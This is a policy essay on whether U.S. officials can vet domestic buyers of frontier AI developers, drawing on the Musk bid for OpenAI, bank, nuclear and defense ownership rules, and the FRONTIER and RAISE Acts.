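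Both attorneys general were already looking into OpenAI's restructuring. California's office had reminded the company that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to The Markup (2025). In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Because OpenAI's mission includes developing artificial general intelligence safely, an attorney general could have argued that a reckless buyer would defeat the charity's purpose, which comes close to testing the buyer's fitness.

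But price also matters under charity law, and that could favor the wrong buyer. Jonathan Macey, a Yale law professor quoted in Dawn's *Musk-led group makes $97.4bn bid for control of OpenAI*, saw a problem for the charity's beneficiaries if OpenAI preferred to sell to someone else for less. A month before the bid, Musk's lawyer had asked the same two attorneys general to make OpenAI auction a major stake in its business, according to Deccan Herald (2025). An auctioned stake goes to the highest bidder, and a buyer who plans to spend nothing on safety might be able to bid more.

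CFIUS would probably have had little to do, since Musk is an American citizen. But OpenAI (2025) notes in its court filing that some of the backers remained unidentified, and CFIUS would have needed their names to know whether it had jurisdiction.

The bid faced so many possible obstacles because, unusually, OpenAI belonged to a charity and one of the bidders was a competitor. If an American investor with no AI business offered $97 billion for a developer that was an ordinary company, the parties would have to file for merger review, but the agencies would find no overlap between the companies' products, and CFIUS would have no jurisdiction. If the controlling shareholders wanted to sell, no official would have the power to ask whether the buyer intended to keep the developer's safety team.

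CFIUS and the antitrust agencies would also have no duty to consider a civil fraud verdict against a buyer who made an offer for an ordinary developer today. *Judge upholds Musk Twitter investor fraud verdict* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge upheld a civil verdict that Musk had defrauded Twitter investors in 2022, leaving up to $2.6 billion in damages at stake. The verdict came after the OpenAI bid. A fitness review would have to consider such a verdict, though reasonable people could disagree about how much weight it deserves.

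So a reckless American buyer with no competing product faces no federal review of its fitness as an owner. It would still need a willing seller, which it is more likely to find at a smaller developer, or at a large one whose controlling owner wants the money.

OpenAI is better protected now than in February 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit must give the state at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the business. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the deal at OpenAI's expense. The agreement contains no explicit veto, so the attorney general would presumably have to go to court to stop a sale. It also covers only OpenAI, and companies that are not controlled by a charity have no similar agreement.

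A bid can also be useful to someone who never completes it. Musk's letter said that OpenAI would have to give the buyers access to its facilities, equipment, records and particular staff. Companies normally allow some of this before a sale so that the buyer can check what it is paying for. OpenAI claimed in a lawsuit that one backer had said on television that the purpose was to get "behind the wall" at the company. OpenAI did not agree to the request, but a developer that badly needed a buyer might show its unreleased models to several bidders, and the existing reviews would do little about an American bidder that saw them and then withdrew.

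### How capability spreads without a sale

Even a perfect review of buyers would cover only one way of obtaining a dangerous model, and it is usually the most expensive one.

Theft is the most obvious alternative to buying a developer. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* will require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Including internal parties is sensible, because an employee with access does not have to break in. The law also makes developers report a theft of weights within 72 hours if it results in death or bodily injury, but a spy who stole a model and used it quietly might cause no death or injury that anyone could trace.

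Developers also publish model weights, which anyone can then download without a review. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power. The developer usually cannot see what they do with the model afterward.

Most users of frontier models never have the weights. They send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, which may be enough for someone who wants help with a cyberattack. The developer can monitor this use and cut a customer off, but it has to know who the customer is. Anthropic could not establish this at short notice when Commerce restricted its models in June 2026.

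A competitor can also collect a model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The new model may not do everything the original can, but the method saves much of the research. One cloud company in the FTC staff's report planned to distill its partner's models. A customer could try the same without permission, and the developer would have to distinguish that customer's requests from ordinary heavy use.

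Finally, staff can change jobs. xAI sued OpenAI over a former xAI engineer, and in June 2026 a judge dismissed the case because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was the second dismissal and that Apple had just sued OpenAI over trade secrets too. These lawsuits protect a company's commercial interests but give the government no say in where a researcher who knows how to build a dangerous model goes next.

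### What a forced sale cannot undo

Governments can order an owner to sell, as China did with Manus and the United States did with Jupiter Systems. Such an order has a serious weakness for a frontier model because the weights can be copied quickly. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes, while the first stage of a CFIUS review lasts 45 days.

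A court could order the former owner to delete every copy, but nobody can prove that none remain. Even if inspectors searched the company's own data centers, they would still have to take its word about drives in a safe or servers abroad. The developer could not update a copy the former owner had kept or monitor its use.

Know-how is even harder to recover, because the former owner's managers cannot forget which training methods worked. A judge could forbid them to use a specific trade secret, but would need a way to detect its use.

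Wrongly approving a buyer is harder to correct than wrongly refusing one. A seller whose buyer is refused may lose money and time but can usually find another, whereas an order issued after a mistaken approval can stop the damage from growing but cannot reverse it. Officials therefore need to act before a buyer gets access, even if their information is incomplete, and so they will sometimes stop harmless deals.

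### Why ownership still matters

Ownership still matters despite these limits, because an owner gets the developer's future models, its computing contracts and the staff who know how everything works. Someone who steals a model gets only that version, which falls behind as soon as the developer trains a better one. The thief also needs enough computing power to run it and people who understand it.

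An owner also influences most of the other ways that capability spreads. It sets the security budget, which affects how easy the weights are to steal. It decides how carefully to check customers, how hard to look for distillation, and whether to publish the weights. When Musk announced his bid, he said it was time for OpenAI to return to being an "open-source, safety-focused force for good", according to SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025). If that had meant publishing the weights of its best models, the change of owner would have made them available to every kind of unsuitable user, with no way to take them back.

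OpenAI's restructuring shows how much safety policy depends on who controls a company. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the restructuring for over a year and made sure that the nonprofit's safety committee kept its power to halt releases, even releases that fall within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A new owner of an ordinary company could quickly abolish such a committee.

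Vetting is also easier because there are so few frontier developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that this makes the industry relatively easy for legal authorities to follow without a large increase in the government's capacity. The same applies to ownership, because officials could examine the handful of deals each year that would transfer control of a leading developer, even though they could not check every user of every model.

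The number of such deals could rise suddenly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes frontier developers as commercially fragile, because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings and they depend on investors' confidence. If one failed, according to the paper, another company would probably buy it. A bankruptcy sale would put pressure on officials to approve a buyer quickly, and the developer might lose many of its security staff while officials decided.

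Ownership is only one point of control. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that no organization controls everything from the computing power to the finished product, and that investors, developers and governments can each refuse something. A good owner can reduce the danger from theft or misuse but not remove it.

### Protectionism, political favor and incumbents

A government that can block a buyer may do so for bad reasons. China did not explain its order on Manus, which leaves room for that suspicion. In the United States, two presidents reached opposite decisions on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel within months, although the steelworks were no less important to security at the time of the second decision.

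A fitness test for American buyers could be worse, because nearly every decision would affect domestic politics. Musk was advising President Trump when he bid for OpenAI, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California were both Democrats. If the federal government had approved the sale, critics would have suspected favoritism. If the two states had blocked it, Musk's supporters would have suspected bias against him. Both suspicions might have been unfair, but a vague standard such as "suitable owner" would make them hard to disprove.

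The companies involved have also tried to use officials against each other. Musk's side wanted the attorneys general to force an auction. In April 2026, shortly before the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI asked the same officials to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). The jury rejected the lawsuit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, but any developer facing an unwelcome bid under a fitness test would have a reason to call the bidder dangerous.

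Excluding potential buyers can also protect the companies that already lead the field. The threat of a takeover gives managers a reason to do their jobs well, and an outside bid can show that insiders are undervaluing an asset. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Goldman that Musk's offer "sets a floor" for what OpenAI's nonprofit should receive. Even if the board thought the offer was worth less than it appeared, it would have to explain why. The offer was therefore useful to the charity, whatever Musk's motives were.

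The effect on a struggling developer could be more serious. Its richest potential buyers would be the other leading developers, which antitrust officials would have reason to reject, and foreign state funds, which CFIUS might reject. If a fitness test also excluded most American buyers from outside the industry, the developer might have to close, and its staff would probably go to the largest companies anyway. Officials could reduce this problem by approving buyers on conditions, such as keeping the safety team and leaving the weights where they are, and rejecting only buyers who refuse those conditions.

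## Owner approval in nuclear power, banking and defense, and proposals for AI

Federal officials vet people who buy nuclear plants and banks, whatever their nationality, but no federal official vets American buyers of a frontier AI developer for their fitness to own it. At contractors that do classified defense work, officials examine foreign owners much more strictly than American ones.

| | Nuclear plant | Bank | Classified contractor |
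|---|---|---|---|
| What the company needs | A license for the reactor | A charter and deposit insurance | A facility clearance |
| What triggers a review | A transfer of the license, or a change in who controls the company that holds it | A buyer gains 25 percent of any class of voting shares, or the power to direct the bank's policies | A foreign interest gains power that could affect classified work |
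| Who decides | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The bank's main federal regulator | The agency that oversees the clearance, usually part of the Defense Department |
| Can officials refuse an American buyer? | Yes | Yes | Not directly, but the company's senior managers need personal clearances |

### Nuclear plants

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody can transfer a reactor license without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. A company that buys the parent of a plant's owner also needs consent, even if the same people keep running the plant. The Act doesn't set a percentage of ownership at which control is transferred.

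The NRC checks whether the new owner can pay for the plant and run it safely. An owner that is not a regulated utility must estimate operating costs for the first five years and show where the money will come from. Owners must also show that they will have enough money to dismantle the plant. To assess technical ability, officials look at the experience of the people who will be in charge, so a financial investor can pass if it keeps a competent operator.

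In October 2018, the NRC let the utility Entergy transfer the closed Vermont Yankee plant to the demolition company NorthStar. The review took about 20 months and dealt largely with whether NorthStar had enough money to finish the cleanup.

The Act also bars any company that foreigners own, control or dominate from holding a reactor license. This rule stopped a proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. Constellation, an American company, and EDF, a French utility, had planned it as equal partners, but Constellation sold its half to EDF in 2010. Two years later, an NRC licensing board ruled that a wholly French-owned project could not get a license. EDF never found a new American partner, and the owners withdrew the application in 2015. Cheap natural gas had also weakened the case for the reactor.

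Congress relaxed the ban in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Owners from India and most members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, can now hold reactor licenses if the NRC finds no threat to national security or public safety. EDF would have had a good chance of approval under this rule. A flat ban on foreign owners is easy to apply, but Congress took 70 years to make an exception for allies. That delay is a reason to let officials judge individual buyers of AI developers.

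### Banks

The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 is the closest model for vetting domestic buyers. A buyer must notify the bank's regulator at least 60 days before taking control. Depending on the bank, the regulator is the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Regulators often presume that a buyer has control at 10 percent of a class of voting shares, for example if the bank's shares are publicly registered or nobody else holds more. They add together the shares of people acting in concert.

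The buyer has to disclose:

- its business history over the past five years, including lawsuits and criminal convictions
- five years of financial statements
- the source of the money
- any plans to sell the bank's assets, merge it or change its management

Officials can refuse a buyer whose finances might endanger the bank, or whose competence, experience or integrity suggests that the purchase would harm depositors or the public. They can also refuse if the buyer withholds information or the deal would hurt competition. They can extend the 60-day review by 30 days, and then twice more by 45 days in certain circumstances, to a maximum of 180 days in total. The buyer can go ahead if they have not objected by the deadline. Officials who object must give their reasons, and the buyer can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court.

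Companies that want control of a bank usually need the Federal Reserve's approval under a separate law, the Bank Holding Company Act, which also limits what other businesses they can own.

The 10 percent presumption can apply to investors who do not want to run a bank. Vanguard and BlackRock manage index funds that hold large stakes in nearly every listed bank. In late 2024 and early 2025, both signed agreements with the FDIC promising to remain passive investors in the banks it supervises.

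Vetting can also fail badly when a buyer lies. In 1981, the Federal Reserve let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy a Washington bank holding company, later called First American, after asking whether the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) would control it and being assured that it would not. BCCI was secretly behind the purchase and controlled the American bank for most of a decade. Regulators in several countries shut BCCI down in July 1991 over widespread fraud, and the Federal Reserve sought a $200 million fine.

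### Defense contractors

A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and the government can suspend the clearance if a foreign owner gains too much influence. Officials consider a company to be under "foreign ownership, control or influence" if a foreign interest has the power to affect it in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work, whether or not the foreign interest uses that power. The contractor must report foreign stakes of 5 percent or more and tell the government when it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, which gives officials time to act before the sale closes.

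The remedy depends on how much influence the owner has. If a small investor cannot appoint directors, a board resolution that denies the investor access to classified information may be enough. An owner with control can often sign a special security agreement, which allows it a representative on the board but requires approved Americans to serve alongside that person.

For the most sensitive work, the government may require a proxy agreement, which CFIUS also uses. Approved Americans, who must hold security clearances, vote the owner's shares and run the company almost as if they owned it. The owner collects the profits and has a say in only a few major decisions, such as selling the company or filing for bankruptcy.

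Many buyers find those terms unattractive. In 1992, the French state-owned company Thomson-CSF tried to buy the missile business of LTV, a bankrupt American conglomerate. The Pentagon wanted a proxy agreement because so much of the work was highly classified. Thomson wanted a special security agreement, could not get one, and withdrew. Loral, an American company, bought the business instead.

A proxy board could suit an AI developer whose only available buyer was rich but unreliable. The buyer's money would keep the company going while the proxy holders controlled the model weights and release decisions. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation already separate money from control in a similar way, but the companies created these arrangements themselves. Buyers would pay less for a company they could not run, and the proxy holders would have little to lose personally if they ran it badly.

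The defense rules would not impose such a board on an American buyer. They exist to protect classified information, and a developer without classified contracts has no security clearance that it could lose.

### The bills before Congress

In nuclear power, banking and defense, officials can withhold something the company needs. An AI developer needs no federal license to train or own a model, so a test for new owners would have to be tied to something else, such as a licensed activity or a register of developers.

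Since mid-2026, the government has had some informal control over model releases. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress says the later go-ahead formalized a practice of government approval. That approval concerns what a model can do, and a change of owner does not trigger a new review.

Earlier licensing proposals for AI also left out owner approval. In 2023, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal proposed a framework under which companies developing sophisticated models would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would have to test their models, manage risks and report incidents, but they would not have to show that their owners were fit.

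The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gets closer. It would create a federal register of "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. These developers could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. They would have to name their large owners, using the same thresholds as New York's RAISE Act (5 percent if the developer is privately held, 50 percent if it is publicly traded).

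The developer would have to renew the statement every year, or sooner if ownership of a model or other reported information changed. For a sale, the renewal would be due by the transfer date. Officials could therefore learn of a new owner as late as the day it received the weights, and they would have no power to reject that owner.

The penalty for operating without a statement or filing a false one would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is at most about 1 percent of a covered developer's annual AI spending. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry a developer more than the penalty.

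*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the proposed register the first federal registry of frontier developers and points out that the Commerce Department would at least know who owns them. But the register would miss some important companies and deals. A lab like Safe Superintelligence, which reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in 2025 before it had sold any product, could fail the revenue test. The register would also miss deals in which a buyer takes a nonexclusive license to a developer's model and hires its team, because the license does not transfer ownership, unless Congress required advance notice of such deals. Requiring notice would add few filings, but a developer might not know in advance how many of its staff would accept the buyer's offers.

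The July bill also includes an emergency power that could be used against a reckless owner. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from how a developer stores a model, so very poor security under a new owner might qualify. But officials would need evidence of imminent danger, and that evidence might come too late.

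LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill because it would have overridden state safety laws. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-led the bill, has since produced a revised version.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that version with two proposals from early December. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The article mentions no clause on ownership changes in any of them, but it is a short summary and could have left out a minor clause.

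| Proposal | Main control | How an owner test could be added | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations assess developers; the government can block dangerous models | Make developers report a buyer 60 days ahead and let officials refuse it | The bill is the least prescriptive of the three, and this would change its character |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Make the approval lapse on a change of control unless officials consent, as with a reactor license | Customers could lose access to a model during a sale, and unreleased models might escape the rule |
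| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models | Have the evaluators report on a buyer's plans before the sale | Most measures would take 18 months to start, and evaluators know models better than they know investors |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would discourage some reckless buyers, since damages would reduce the developer's value. It would be less of a deterrent to a buyer who acquired the developer through a company with few other assets.

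### New York's law and the missing successor clause

New York's RAISE Act also makes large developers report changes of ownership, but it sets no waiting period before a sale. Governor Hochul signed the amended Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must renew their disclosure statements every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model or other reported information changes.

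If someone buys the whole company, it is still the developer and keeps its duties under the Act. But the main duty is to follow a safety framework that the company writes itself. A new owner could weaken the framework considerably, as long as it still covered every required subject and the company published the changes and a justification within 30 days.

Someone who buys only the model may not take on the developer's duties. The Act defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model or started to, and a buyer that runs a finished model has done neither. Further training would probably bring the buyer under the Act, because the computing used for the original training run counts toward the threshold. Even then, the duties that apply only to large developers would not cover a buyer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of $500 million or less in the previous year.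 One penalty clause refers to "any person" who operates a large model without a disclosure statement, so the state could argue that a buyer has to file one anyway.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with this problem by transferring the developer's responsibilities to anyone who received the full intellectual property rights to a model. The 2026 amendment replaced the whole article, and the new definitions contain no such rule. Lawmakers probably dropped it when they rewrote the definitions to match California's law, which also lacks one.

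Restoring the clause would add little burden, since no one would have duties under it until a model was sold. But the old wording applied only if the seller kept no rights, so a seller could have avoided it by keeping a token right to use the model. A better rule would put the duties on anyone who holds the weights and decides how to use them. It would need an exception for cloud companies that only store a model for someone else.

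New York is also well placed to go further. The Act's new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which must already approve changes of control at state-chartered banks, insurers and licensed cryptocurrency companies. The department's staff know how to investigate a buyer's finances and character but have much less experience with AI. The office can write rules, but it would probably need a new law to refuse an owner.

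### A 30 percent stake under a bank-style rule

Suppose Congress created a register of developers and added the tests from the Change in Bank Control Act. An American investor with no AI business agrees to pay $6 billion for 30 percent of the votes in a privately held developer worth $20 billion. Under current law, the deal would probably close after the 30-day wait for merger review.

Under the new rule, 30 percent is above the 25 percent threshold, so the investor has to notify the regulator even if the founders hold more. It discloses its finances, its legal history, its backers and its plans for the developer. Officials then apply the bank tests, with the public in place of depositors:

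- Competence: the investor has never run an AI company, but officials could accept this if the existing managers and security staff are staying.
- Integrity: officials look for fraud, broken commitments to regulators and hidden partners.
- Finances: officials ask whether the investor borrowed so much that it would need to cut the security budget or sell the weights to repay its lenders.

Suppose the investor is honest and well funded but plans to halve the time spent on testing before each release. Bank regulators can consider a buyer's plans, and an AI regulator could likewise refuse this investor or accept a binding promise to keep the current testing. A clear rule on minimum testing for every developer would be fairer, because without one the founders could make the same cut without needing approval.

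The most obvious drawback is delay. A developer that spends $500 million a month would spend about $3 billion during a full 180-day review, half of what the investor is paying. A company close to running out of money might not last that long. Officials could let the investor provide the money immediately in exchange for nonvoting shares, which would convert into voting shares if the investor passed the review.

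Complicated share structures would also make owner-approval rules harder to apply. Thirty percent of Anthropic's Class A shares would carry only about 15 percent of its general vote, because the founders' single share outweighs all the others. The bank rule would still require a notice, since it applies to 25 percent of any class, and it would also cover a sale of the founders' share. It would be less clear what to do when a founder resigned or a new trustee joined Anthropic's trust, because nobody would have bought anything. Bank regulators partly address changes like this by letting someone who inherits a controlling stake take it first and notify them within 90 days.

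The same purchase would not appear in New York's disclosures or the July FRONTIER register, because the stake is below 50 percent. A lower threshold would include it, but at 10 percent the regulator would soon be negotiating with index funds over agreements to remain passive investors.

A bank-style rule would not require vetting of current owners. Bank regulators can rely mainly on vetting people when they buy, because examiners inspect the bank afterward and officials can remove managers who endanger it. If an AI regulator lacked these powers, an owner could pass the review and then dismiss the safety team a year later.
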